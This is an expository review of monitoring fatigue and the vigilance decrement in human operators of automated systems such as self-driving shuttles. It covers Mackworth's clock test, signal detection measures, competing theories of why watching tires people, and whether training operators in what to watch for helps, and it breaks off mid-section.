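# Monitoring fatigue in operators of automated systems, and whether training them in what to watch for offsets it

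## What is monitoring fatigue, and what is training supposed to do about it?

Monitoring fatigue is the tiredness, strain and loss of engagement that a person feels after prolonged watching. It matters most in jobs where automation does the work and a person stands by in case it fails, as in air traffic control, nuclear power plants, hospital monitoring and, more recently, self-driving vehicles. People in these jobs can end a shift exhausted even if they have done very little. They may also notice less as the shift goes on, but that is a separate problem, and training might help with one but not the other.

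Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied eight shuttle operators in Linköping, Sweden. All are professional bus drivers, with around 15 years' experience on average. They drive city buses themselves, but software drives the shuttles, which cover a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb at about 13 kilometres an hour. On board, the operators watch the road, look after the passengers and take manual control if something goes wrong. In 1970 Thomas Sheridan called this kind of change a shift from active to supervisory control. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter concerned mainly with tank crews, gives it as a reason why a research problem from the Second World War has persisted.

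A vigilance task requires someone to watch or listen over a long period for signals that are rare and come at unpredictable times. The target is the event or fault that the watcher is supposed to notice, such as a cyclist whom a shuttle's sensors have missed. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detections, or the slowing of responses, as a watch goes on. Someone who consistently misses a third of all targets throughout a watch performs badly but shows no decrement. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring a system that demands little or no action, unlike the fatigue of continuous effortful control, such as driving for hours in heavy traffic.

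A target is unclear if nobody has told the watcher what it looks like, or if the watcher cannot describe it in advance. A rare or faint target can still be clear, because a radar operator, for example, knows what a blip looks like. Researchers at Coventry University studied unclear targets by asking experienced drivers to watch between three and nine simulated self-driving cars on control-room screens. When something looked wrong, the drivers had to decide whether a standby driver should step in. The targets were unclear because nobody can list everything that might look wrong on a road.

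Fatigue, the decrement and complacency often occur together, but one can be present without the others, as happened on the Linköping shuttles. During the first and last hours of an afternoon shift, the operators rated their sleepiness every five minutes on a scale from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Most ratings stayed low, though they rose by about one point for every fifty minutes of driving. Yet eye-tracking glasses showed that the operators missed 21% of the looks to the left that Ahlström and colleagues judged necessary, 38% of those to the right and 58% of those to the rear. They spread their glances in almost the same way in the last hour as in the first, so the gaps in their checking were there from the start and did not grow over the shift.

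The missed glances might reflect complacency. Ahlström and colleagues offer overreliance on the vehicle as one explanation, but the operators may have used peripheral vision, which the eye-tracking glasses do not record. A missed glance also doesn't necessarily mean that the operator failed to notice the target.

A new operator who distrusts the machine and checks it constantly may catch every fault and finish exhausted, which is fatigue with no decrement and no complacency. An operator who expects many targets, finds few and becomes reluctant to report doubtful ones will detect fewer over time, even without being tired.

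### Mackworth's clock test

Research on sustained watching began with a practical failure during the Second World War. British aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. Although they were well trained and had good reason to care, they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied a simplified version of the task in the laboratory.

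Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the clock test that Mackworth published in 1948. A 6-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between.

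The National Academies report that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes of the two-hour watch and then declined more gradually. Shalev describes the early drop as drastic and says that performance recovered fully after the half-hour break. Later experiments with many other tasks found a similar pattern. The decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. When the task is especially demanding, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

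Mackworth also tried two variations that bear on training. In one, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. The waiting made them worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. In the other, a second display showed an imaginary aircraft, with a warning to be on high alert and expect more skips while it was in a danger zone. This made no difference. Shalev concludes that making people more explicitly aware of a task's aims does not relieve the decrement, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one condition. The warning was only about when to expect skips. Participants already knew what a skip looked like, and the imaginary aircraft gave them no real reason to care about one.

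These results are all counts of skips that people saw or missed. They are evidence about detection, and we can't infer from them how tired anyone felt.

### Sensitivity and caution

A count of missed targets leaves out false alarms, so a watcher who reports everything would get a perfect score. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers began using in the early 1960s, accounts for both kinds of error. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) describes four possible outcomes: the watcher reports a target that is there (a hit), fails to report it (a miss), reports one that is not there (a false alarm), or reports nothing when there is no target (a correct rejection).

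In signal detection theory, every event gives the watcher some evidence that it is a target. Targets give more on average, but the amount varies, so the evidence from targets and non-targets forms two overlapping bell curves. The watcher reports a target whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is how well the watcher tells targets from non-targets, measured as the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, is how much evidence the watcher needs before reporting a target, measured as the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves.

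Both can be worked out from the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Let z stand for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. Put the non-target curve at 0, the target curve at d' and the threshold at k. Then z(false alarms) is −k and z(hits) is d' − k. Subtracting one from the other leaves d'. The distance of the threshold from the midpoint is k − d'/2, which comes to minus half their sum:

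d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Suppose a watcher starts a shift with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, and the hit rate later falls to 75%. Interpreting that fall requires knowing the later false alarm rate as well.

| Point in the watch | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, with more caution | 75% | 1.2% | 2.93 | 0.79 |
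| Later, with less sensitivity | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Later, with attention gone one sixth of the time | 75% | 4.2% | 2.41 | 0.53 |

If false alarms have fallen to 1.2%, the watcher tells targets from non-targets about as well as before (d' is almost unchanged) but needs more evidence before reporting a target. If false alarms are still at 5%, d' has dropped and the watcher has become worse at telling them apart. The value of c rises in that case too, although the threshold has not moved, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint shifts when the target curve moves towards the threshold.

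In the last row, the watcher performs just as well as at the start for five sixths of the time, and is looking away or thinking about something else for the remaining sixth. Hits and false alarms both fall by a sixth, so the formulas give lower sensitivity and more caution, even though neither changed while the watcher was paying attention.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether watchers become less sensitive to signals or more cautious about reporting them. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of work, traces the argument. In 1977 John Swets found that watchers almost always became more cautious and that a loss of sensitivity was uncommon. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that much of this loss could be an artefact.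 Many modern tasks are so short or easy that people make hardly any false alarms, so the false alarm rate can barely fall as they grow more cautious. Only their hits decrease, which lowers d', the calculated measure of sensitivity, even if their actual sensitivity hasn't changed.

The review concludes that the artefact is real but that sensitivity does sometimes decline, which seems fair. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a method that avoids the artefact and found evidence of lost sensitivity, greater caution and more frequent lapses in the same experiment. But when other researchers applied the method to a different large data set, they found lapses where an earlier analysis had found lost sensitivity. A fall in d' alongside almost no false alarms therefore may not reflect a loss of sensitivity.

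Caution can be appropriate, since the best threshold depends on how rare targets are and on how harmful each kind of error is. Gawron gives the rule in terms of β, an older measure of the criterion. β is the likelihood of the evidence if a target is present divided by its likelihood if none is, taken at the point where the watcher should start to report. The best value of β is the ratio of non-targets to targets, multiplied by the sum of the value of a correct rejection and the harm of a false alarm, and divided by the sum of the value of a hit and the harm of a miss.

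In a watch like Mackworth's, with one target in a hundred events, an ideal watcher with a d' of 2.93 should set β at 99 if targets and non-targets matter equally, and would catch only about 46% of the targets. If targets matter fifty times as much, β falls to about 2 and the ideal watcher catches about 89%. A person who believes that faults matter little thus has some reason not to report doubtful ones, whether tired or fresh. Telling that person how serious a missed fault is might increase the number of reports without making the person any more alert.

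### Measuring the tiredness

These calculations don't measure fatigue, which researchers mostly assess by asking people about it. The NASA Task Load Index asks people to rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance, usually as soon as they have finished the task. The National Academies report that vigilance tasks score towards the top of this scale, above mental arithmetic, with mental demand and frustration contributing most.

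The index measures workload, though, and has no item for tiredness. Ten minutes of difficult monitoring may produce a high score without tiring the operator much. Workload scores are therefore best treated as indirect evidence about fatigue.

The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire comes closer. People normally fill it in before and after a task so that researchers can measure the change. The engagement items cover energy, motivation and concentration. The distress items cover tension, low mood, and a lack of confidence and control. Another scale covers worry, including intrusive thoughts. Falling engagement and rising distress over a watch correspond fairly well to the loss of engagement and the strain in the definition of monitoring fatigue.

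Some studies ask people how tired they are. Thackray and colleagues did so in 1977 with people who had spent an hour watching a simulated air traffic display for aircraft that strayed from their altitude. The participants reported feeling more fatigued, bored, strained and irritated than before the task, and less attentive. In another experiment, which the National Academies also describe, fatigue ratings rose by 120 percent over a 40-minute watch. That percentage depends heavily on how low the first rating was.

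The most useful experiments record both detection and feelings. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* did this with people watching for hazards during simulated automated driving. Their performance declined, and they rated the monitoring as demanding and distressing and reported struggling to stay engaged. But detection can improve without people feeling better. In 1991 Warm and colleagues gave watchers brief whiffs of peppermint or lily of the valley. These watchers detected more targets than people who received plain air, but they rated the work as no less demanding and felt no less stressed. Designers of a training course with similar results could call it a success based on detections alone, even though the trainees felt no better.

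*Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) has the opposite gap. It reports interviews with six drivers who supervised a self-driving minibus in Didcot, England. The drivers said they were less tired than after a normal bus shift, but nobody measured their performance.

### What training might change

Purpose-focused training teaches operators what they are watching for and why. Part of it is target training, which covers what the targets look like, where and when they arise, and what precedes them. On the Linköping shuttles, for instance, snow, rain and leaves can confuse the sensors and set off emergency braking, and an operator could learn to recognise the conditions in which this happens. The rest of the training explains why the operator needs to watch, which in this case might be that passengers can fall when the shuttle brakes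 hard.

In feedback training, people practice monitoring and are told about their hits, misses and false alarms. Researchers call this feedback "knowledge of results". A course may combine it with purpose-focused training, but the two are different treatments, so a benefit from feedback does not show that purpose-focused training would have worked.

The argument for purpose-focused training is that operators who know what a fault looks like can stop treating every flicker as a possible fault, so watching should take less effort. Operators who know why monitoring matters should also find it easier to keep going. This is plausible, but it contains three claims that could be true or false independently of one another.

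One idea is that unclear targets make watching more tiring. A proper test would give two groups the same display, with targets equally rare and equally faint, and tell only one group what the targets look like. Both groups would rate their fatigue before and after watching. If the targets also differed in faintness between the groups, the result would be hard to interpret, because people report a higher workload when targets are harder to see.

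Another claim is that purpose-focused training reduces the fatigue. Testing this requires comparing the fatigue of trained and untrained people after the same watch. A better hit rate would not show that training reduced fatigue. Evidence that unclear targets are tiring would not show it either, since a course might not make the targets clearer, or might add to people's work by giving them more to look for.

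The remaining claim is that such training preserves detection. Testing it requires hit and false-alarm rates for each stage of the watch, since an average over the whole session can hide changes over time. If trained watchers fall from 95% hits to 80% while untrained watchers fall from 85% to 70%, the training has improved detection and is useful for safety, but the decrement is 15 percentage points in both groups. The benefit also may not transfer, meaning carry over to a different task or to the same task without the training aids. An operator who has learned to spot ten recorded faults in a classroom might not notice an eleventh kind on the road.

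## Why does watching for rare events tire people?

Whether training can make watching less tiring depends on why it is tiring, and researchers disagree about that. For decades most of them thought vigilance tasks were dull but easy, and that people missed targets because they had too little stimulation to stay alert. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues instead that these tasks are mentally demanding and stressful.

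Researchers now have four main explanations. Watching may drain a limited supply of attention, or it may give people too little to do. People may hold back effort because it brings them little in return, or they may lose track of the goal. Most of these ideas were first meant to explain why people miss targets, so readers often have to infer what they predict about tiredness.

### Running out of attention

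People who watch a screen for rare faults have to judge every event, including the harmless ones. According to the depletion account, each judgement draws on a limited mental capacity, which psychologists call attentional resources, and an unbroken watch leaves no time for that capacity to recover. As it runs down, watchers get worse at the task, and the effort of continuing with less capacity tires them. If this is right, they should report high workload and strain even when the task looks trivial, and harder judgements should tire them more.

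Grier, Warm and colleagues tested this account against the idea that repetition makes watchers respond without thinking, in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003). Sixty-four students acted as quality inspectors in an electronics factory. For 50 minutes they watched images of parts on a screen, 20 a minute, each shown for a fifth of a second. Every image showed a large green dot with a smaller dot on either side. Both small dots were 1 centimetre from the large one in a good part, while one was 1.5 centimetres away in a damaged part. Five percent of the parts were damaged, so each student judged 1,000 images to find 50 damaged parts.

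In one experiment, half of the students pressed a key when they saw a damaged part. The other half pressed it for every good part and did nothing for damaged ones. Ian Robertson and colleagues had designed this reversed version in 1997 to make responding automatic. If watching is mindless, the reversed version should be especially mindless, and people should rate it as less demanding than the standard one.

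Average workload ratings were almost identical in the two versions of the task and fell towards the top of the NASA Task Load Index, while a separate group who sorted playing cards by suit gave ratings towards the bottom. Detection declined in both versions, but more steeply in the standard one. On the Dundee questionnaire, watchers started close to the average of a large British sample and finished with more distress and less engagement than that average. Their worry about their performance also rose, from 0.20 standard deviations below the average to 0.56 above it.

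These results make it hard to maintain that watching is effortless. But only 16 people in each version rated their workload, too few to show that the versions are equally demanding. The card sorters also worked for four minutes rather than 50. Worrying about one's performance is different from attending to the dots, and Grier and colleagues did not separately report thoughts unrelated to the task, which would indicate mind wandering. A high workload rating also doesn't show that anything has run out, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull is hard work too.

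Detection studies also support the depletion theory. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite experiments in which more demanding tasks produced a larger decrement, and one in which sleep deprivation made the decrement worse. These findings fit the theory but do not measure depletion. Without a separate measure of resources, the theory is circular, because researchers infer low resources from poor performance and then use them to explain it. Mehta and Parasuraman (2013), in *Neuroergonomics*, acknowledge this criticism and argue that brain measurements can answer it.

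Vigilance researchers have relied most on measuring the speed of blood in the middle cerebral artery, which carries about 80% of the blood flow in each half of the brain. An ultrasound device on a headband can track it while a person works. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes an experiment that Mayleben and colleagues published in 1998. People watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes and reported changes in their length. Detections and blood flow both fell over the half hour. Another group watched the same display for the same time without having to detect anything, and their blood flow stayed level.

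Mehta and Parasuraman regard that comparison as critical. Looking at lines for half an hour with no task provides very little stimulation, so if monotony slowed blood flow, it should have slowed most in the people without a task.

A later experiment, on a simulated air traffic display, varied how much watching people had to do. Some received a cue before each critical event and could relax until it came. Neither performance nor blood flow declined when the cues were perfectly reliable. Both declined when the cues were 80% or 40% reliable, or absent, and blood flow fell more the less people could rely on the cues.

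Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, doubt that people tire because they run out of cognitive resources. They note that after decades of research, nobody has produced an agreed definition of these resources. The brain's total blood flow and energy use hardly change when a person takes up a task. Local blood flow changes by 5% at most, and extra blood in a region doesn't mean that the region uses much more energy. They suggest that mental work strengthens connections between neurons throughout the waking day, and that people tire as this load builds up, until sleep reduces it.

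The blood-flow evidence doesn't rule out that people simply tried less hard as the watch went on. Their brains would then do less work, and blood flow would fall as well. The group without a task had no effort to withdraw, so its steady blood flow fits this explanation as well as it fits depletion. These experiments also link blood flow to missed targets rather than to ratings of tiredness, so any link to how tired people felt is an assumption.

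### Having too little to do

According to the underload account, watching for rare events tires people because it is monotonous. Almost nothing happens, so watchers get bored, gradually stop engaging with the display, and turn to their own thoughts. On this view, the tiredness is mostly listlessness, so it should be greatest when people have least to do, and giving them more to do should relieve it.

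Hemmerich and colleagues list performance evidence for this account. People have performed worse on an undemanding watch alone than with a second task added, and better when researchers made the watch more varied or engaging. People also report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on. Most of this evidence concerns detection and attention, though, and the best evidence on fatigue comes from driving simulators.

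In *Active and passive fatigue states* (2001), Desmond and Hancock distinguished the fatigue of continuous control from the fatigue of monitoring, which they thought would develop over several hours of apparently doing nothing. Saxby, Matthews and colleagues tested this distinction in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013) and found that monitoring fatigue developed much sooner.

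In the first experiment, 108 students spent 10, 30 or 50 minutes in a simulated car. One group had to correct for frequent gusts of wind, and another drove normally. The third group sat in a fully automated car and watched two red diamonds on the display, one of which would turn into an arrow if the automation failed, though this never happened. All three groups passed the same schools, farms and factories, and the scenery changed every ten minutes to keep the view from being dull.

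The drivers in the wind reported the highest workload and those in the automated car the lowest. Engagement, which covers energy, interest and concentration, fell in every group, but most in the automated car. The change from before to after the drive accounted for 74% of the relevant variation in engagement scores in the automated car, compared with 32% in normal driving and 14% in the wind. Distress rose most in the wind. The drivers with the lightest workload therefore lost the most engagement, which is the reverse of what we would expect if workload alone were tiring. *Do road users get tired sooner when workload is low?*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, attributes passive fatigue to having too little to do rather than too little to see.

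In a second experiment on what this might mean for safety, another 168 students went through the same three conditions for 10 or 30 minutes. Then the wind stopped, the automation switched off, and everyone drove by hand along the same straight road. About two and a half minutes later, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

| Condition before the emergency | Average time to brake | Average time to steer |
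|---|---|---|
| Wind gusts | 1.16 seconds | 0.65 seconds |
| Normal driving | 1.22 seconds | not given in figures |
| Full automation | 1.38 seconds | 1.02 seconds |

At 50 kilometres an hour, the difference in braking between automated and normal driving is about two metres. Most drivers in the experiment hit the van, including all 28 who had spent 30 minutes in the automated car.

The van appeared after the monitoring had ended, so the slow responses are evidence about people who have just taken back control, not about how well they would have spotted a fault while the automation was running. The students in the automated car might also have been slow because they were out of practice, whereas the others had just driven for 10 or 30 minutes. But once the students from the automated car had settled in, they kept a steadier position in the lane than the drivers who had been in the wind.

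Grier's inspectors found watching demanding, and Saxby's passengers did not. Both results are probably right, because the inspectors made a judgement every three seconds, while the passengers waited for a single warning that never came. The best evidence for each theory comes from the kind of watching that suits it. A safety operator on a shuttle might spend an hour watching much as Saxby's passengers did, then have a few minutes at a busy crossing that are more like the inspectors' work.

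Some researchers therefore place underload and overload at opposite ends of one scale, with the best performance in the middle. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a recent study in which people's performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady at an intermediate level. They add that this result does not always replicate.

If people tire because they have too little to do, a second activity should help. Gerald Matthews, one of Saxby's co-authors, presented several experiments on this in a 2017 talk. *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations* reports that phone conversations and a trivia game reduced the loss of engagement but did not make people respond faster in an emergency. Answering text messages while the car drove itself raised distress and lowered engagement, yet people responded faster when the emergency came. Keeping people interested therefore seems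 to be different from keeping them alert.

### Effort that brings no return

A third view is that people could keep watching well but, without quite deciding to, stop putting in the effort. One version is the resource-control account, which Hemmerich and colleagues describe. In this account, a person has the same amount of attention throughout a watch, but the mind wanders by default, and keeping it on the display takes executive control, the ability to direct one's own attention. As watchers adjust to how rare targets are, they slip into less effortful ways of doing the task. Their control weakens, and more of their attention goes to unrelated thoughts.

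The opportunity-cost account offers a reason for the slippage. While people work, they weigh the benefit of continuing against what else they could be doing, usually without being aware of it. Watching for rare events compares badly because people find nothing nearly every time they look. Tiredness would then be the feeling that arises when the alternatives outweigh the benefit of continuing. It should build up faster when a watch seems pointless and lift quickly when the stakes go up, even without rest.

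Chong and Baldwin describe a possible mechanism in the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem structure that supplies almost all of the cortex's norepinephrine. Regions at the front of the brain send it information about the costs and benefits of the current task. When background firing in the locus coeruleus is moderate, relevant events stand out from irrelevant ones and people stay on task more easily. When the firing is too high or too low, relevant and irrelevant events all compete for attention. Researchers can't easily record from this structure during a watch, so they use pupil size as an indirect measure of its activity. In a study by Körber and colleagues, people who monitored an automated car showed steadily shrinking pupils and reported more mind wandering at the end.

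Incentives test more directly whether attention gets used up. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards improve performance during a watch, but only briefly. Mackworth's participants also recovered sharply when, after an hour, a telephone message urged them to try harder. It is hard to see how a phone call could have restored their attention if it had simply been used up.

Depletion might still explain how a tired person can briefly perform well. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a proposal that the brain keeps a reserve of glycogen, a stored sugar, and releases it only when a task seems worth the fuel. This would combine depletion with motivation, but nobody has yet shown that glycogen plays this part in the vigilance decrement.

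Only one of the incentive studies that Chong and Baldwin discuss directly concerns tiredness. Bier and colleagues turned simulated driving into a game that rewarded people for steering well and avoiding hazards, and the players took longer to report fatigue. But the players were driving the car themselves, and the game gave them something to do as well as a reward, so the underload account explains the result equally well.

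Saxby and colleagues suggest making the task harder once people are tired, to test whether they have run out of capacity or are withholding effort. The harder task should expose a lack of capacity, but it should prompt people who are holding back to try again. In a simulator study that Matthews and Desmond reported in 2002, tired drivers steered less accurately on straight roads but not on bends, where driving takes more work. They also made fewer small steering corrections on the straights. These results point to withheld effort, at least in steering. Saxby and colleagues think their own results fit the same explanation, but call it tentative because they did not vary how hard the final drive was.

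If people in the automated car were holding back effort, they do not seem to have done so on purpose. They reported as much concentration on the task as people who drove normally, and no more avoidance, but they found the task less challenging.

Helton and Russell (2015), who defend the depletion theory, complain that critics have confused it with the idea that people run out of willpower. They argue that specific executive processing resources decline. The correction is fair, but it brings the theory closer to its rival, which holds that executive control weakens. An experiment showing that watchers lose control of their attention would therefore not show which theory is right.

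### A goal that fades

A person's intention to keep watching can also weaken. Saxby and colleagues discuss a version of this idea that draws on the work of the psychologist Robert Hockey. In a monotonous task, the goal becomes less active in the mind over time. People know they should be putting in effort and notice that they aren't, and they experience this conflict as fatigue.

This gives another explanation of why wind gusts kept drivers engaged. Each gust required a correction, which reminded drivers of their goal of staying in the lane. Nothing in the automated car did this, so people had to remind themselves. If this explanation is right, any event that reminds people of their goal should relieve fatigue, even if it adds little work and brings no reward.

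The evidence is thin, though. Saxby and colleagues did not measure how active participants' goals were. Gusts also supply work and challenge, so either a faded goal or underload could explain the simulator results. Mackworth's telephone message might have worked by refreshing the goal or by raising the stakes. Testing a neutral reminder with no encouragement would distinguish these explanations, if people also rated their tiredness.

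### Does the laboratory create the decrement?

All of these accounts assume that something about watching itself causes the decline. Peter Hancock, who had helped to define passive fatigue, questioned this in 2013. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, he argued that the vigilance decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term for illness caused by treatment. In his view, experimenters produce the decline they study by imposing an artificial watching task on people who did not choose it and would not otherwise do it.

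Some evidence supports him. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of people inspecting mammograms for signs of cancer, where a miss has serious consequences. The inspectors' sensitivity did not fall over time. People also perform better on vigilance tasks when they can set the pace. The Linköping shuttle operators, who were doing their ordinary job, showed no drop in checking over a shift.

Hemmerich and colleagues reply that vigilance does decline in realistic settings, including automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. This answers the claim that only artificial tasks produce a decline, but not Hancock's claim that people decline because someone else makes them monitor, since employers do that too. If Hancock is right about this, vigilance should decline in any job where operators have no say in what they monitor or for how long.

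Being able to choose when to use automation may not be enough to prevent fatigue, however. In another simulator experiment that Matthews presented, drivers could switch on full automation for five minutes at a time. Distress rose more during the drive among the 44 who used it than among the 49 who did not. Because the drivers chose whether to use it, we can't be sure that the automation caused the difference, but having the choice didn't protect those who used it.

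### Lost sensitivity, caution and lapses

Researchers dispute why watchers miss targets, and each explanation leads us to expect a different kind of failure. People who are short of processing capacity should become less able to tell targets from non-targets. Those who see little point in the task might demand more evidence before reporting anything, and those whose minds have wandered should miss even obvious targets. Thomson and colleagues attribute much of the decrement to caution and, according to Hemmerich and colleagues, think that watchers grow cautious for reasons of motivation and effort.

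McCarley and Yamani's 2021 method uses psychometric curves to separate the three kinds of failure. Researchers show people targets of varying strength and plot how often they report each one, which rises as the targets get stronger. If watchers lose sensitivity, the curve becomes flatter. If they grow more cautious about reporting, it shifts towards the stronger targets. If their attention lapses, the top of the curve drops because they sometimes miss even the strongest targets.

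McCarley and Yamani found all three, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies with the same approach have found only caution and lapses to be robust. This counts against the simplest form of depletion theory, which implies that watchers become worse at judging what they see. It doesn't refute the theory, because some of its supporters expect exhausted people to lapse.

The dispute is still open, and Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that the field has no single theory that explains the vigilance decrement in all settings. They also note that the familiar curve, in which performance drops steeply early on, describes group averages and that individual watchers rarely follow it. Different people, or the same person at different points in a shift, may tire for different reasons.

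### What the explanations imply for training

If watching drains attention, training people in what to watch for should make it less tiring, because each event would take less work to judge. Explaining why the watch matters would not make events easier to judge, and it might lead people to try harder and tire sooner.

If operators tire because they have too little to do, simplifying the task could tire them more. Training would need to make the watch more interesting, for example by teaching operators what tends to happen before a fault, so that they have something to check for on a quiet stretch of road. They might then feel less tired but respond no faster, as happened with the trivia game.

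Both parts of purpose-focused training should help if people withdraw effort because it brings no return. An explanation can raise the value operators place on catching a fault, and target training can make them more likely to notice one when they look. But faults remain as rare as before, so an operator who checks carefully for months and finds nothing may still conclude that the effort is wasted.

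Operators may finish a course with a clear goal and still lose sight of it halfway through a shift. If so, the timing of instruction matters more than its content, and a short reminder during the watch should help them more than another hour in the classroom.

Training may also leave fatigue unchanged, even if it helps operators catch more faults. We should expect this if people tire because someone else has imposed the watch on them, or because mental activity builds up a load that only sleep can clear.

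## Is watching more tiring when the target is unclear?

The argument for training operators in what to watch for holds only if not knowing makes the work more tiring. Vigilance researchers have rarely tested this, because they nearly always tell participants exactly what a target looks like. They make the task difficult in other ways, such as dimming the target, moving it around the screen, or having people compare it with something they saw earlier. All of these targets could be called unclear, but they place different demands on the watcher.

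Suppose a security guard is watching a car park on camera.

| What is unclear | What the guard knows |
|---|---|
| What counts as a target | Something odd may happen |
| Which of many targets will come | It could be any of twenty stolen vehicles, a break-in or a fight |
| How the target differs from a remembered standard | The van is slightly longer than the usual model, but no usual model is in view |
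| Where or when the target will appear | The van is white with a broken headlight, and could use any of six entrances at any time |
| Whether the target is visible | The van is white with a broken headlight, and there is thick fog |

Strictly speaking, the guard who is waiting for something odd has an unclear target. The guard with the long list also has one to some extent, since no list covers everything. The other guards know what they are looking for but have trouble finding it. Experiments on targets that are hard to find can show that difficult watching is tiring, but they can't show that vague instructions make watching tiring.

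A formula that Harry Jerison proposed in 1959, and that Warm and Berch later modified, gives an idea of what researchers have concentrated on. The National Academies use it to organise their review:

P = f(M, S, U, B, C)

In the formula, performance (P) depends on which sense the watcher uses (M), how much the signal stands out (S), uncertainty about when and where it will appear (U), the background of harmless events (B) and the complexity of the task (C). The formula has no term for how much the watcher knows about what a target looks like, and it describes performance rather than tiredness.

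### Faint targets

A faint target is hard to distinguish from a harmless event. In signal detection terms, the distributions of evidence for the two overlap more, so more events could be either one, and the watcher has to examine them more closely. If the target is also brief, the watcher can miss it by glancing away for a moment.

Workload ratings rise as targets become harder to see, as Gluckman and colleagues found in 1988 using the NASA Task Load Index. According to the National Academies, Galinsky and colleagues confirmed this a year later and found that ratings also varied with how fast events came.

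People also miss more signals when the target is unclear. They detect stronger signals more often and more steadily over time, and they detect longer signals more often, up to about four seconds. In 1977 Corcoran and colleagues made the sounds in a listening task abruptly louder halfway through, and people detected more signals for the rest of the session.

*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) cites an experiment in which 20% of the items were targets. After ten minutes, the detection rate had fallen from 97% to 93% for high-contrast targets and from 95% to 83% for low-contrast ones. Percentages near 100 can disguise the size of a change, but the fall for low-contrast targets is also larger on the z scale from which researchers calculate sensitivity, at about 0.7 compared with 0.4 for high-contrast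 targets.

A faint target therefore makes watching more demanding and less reliable. It is less certain that it also makes watching more tiring, because the people in the automated car in Saxby's study lost the most engagement even though they had the lightest workload.

### Comparing with a remembered standard

Deciding which of two paint samples is darker is easy when both are on the table, but harder when you have to remember one from an hour ago. Vigilance researchers call the first kind of task simultaneous and the second successive.

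The factory inspectors in the experiment by Grier and colleagues had a simultaneous task, because they could identify a damaged part by comparing its two small dots. In a damaged part, one dot was further from the centre than the other. If the two dots had always been equally far from the centre, but slightly further out in damaged parts, the inspectors would have had to remember the normal distance.

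A successive task should take more mental work because the watcher must hold the standard in working memory while judging each new event. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell markedly during a watch when people had to compare events with a remembered standard and the events came quickly. Sensitivity stayed stable when each event contained all the information needed for the comparison.

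A faster display also makes targets a smaller share of events, which could have explained the effect of speed. If one target appears every minute, it is one of five events on a slow display but one of thirty on a fast one. Parasuraman and others tested this by adjusting the number of targets to keep that share constant. According to the National Academies, people still did worse when events came faster.

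Later experiments suggest that memory load is one of several things that can make a watch demanding enough to reduce sensitivity. In 1983 Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang found that sensitivity also fell in a simultaneous task if the images were degraded. In 1987 Parasuraman and Mouloua found that sensitivity fell in a successive task at all three difficulty levels they tested, and in a simultaneous task when the targets were hard to distinguish.

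*The effect of event rate on sustained attention and stress states* (2002), a Texas Tech University thesis, reports a similar pattern in the 42 studies that See and colleagues pooled. The loss of sensitivity depended on whether the task was simultaneous or successive, how fast events came, and whether people were judging sensory features or symbols such as numbers. However, some of the apparent loss may be people becoming more cautious in their responses. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* raises this objection specifically about fast tasks that load memory.

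These findings are about detection. In Gluckman and colleagues' study, people rated workload as uniformly high for simultaneous and successive tasks. The ratings may have been too near the top of the scale to show a difference, but they did rise when signals were harder to see, so they had some room to increase. If comparing with memory takes extra work, these ratings don't clearly show it.

Some evidence on felt fatigue comes from an experiment that Warm and colleagues published in 1989. On three consecutive 12-hour days, participants did four one-hour vigilance tasks, with either heavy or light data entry in between. They became more drowsy, strained and fatigued over each day and across the three days, and reported more physical complaints. These changes were greatest with the successive task and the heavy data entry. The National Academies suggest that people worked harder to keep up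 their performance on the successive task, and were more tired and strained as a result.

The heavy data entry also contributed, so comparing with memory might matter much less on an ordinary shift. But if the National Academies' explanation is right, people can keep detecting targets but become more tired doing so. Training that made the comparison easier might then make operators less tired without changing their hit rate, and researchers who counted only hits would miss this benefit.

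### Uncertain place and time

A guard who knows exactly what the van looks like still has to decide which of six entrances to watch. While watching one, the guard neglects the others and has to remember which to check next. Not knowing when the van will come also makes it hard to take a break.

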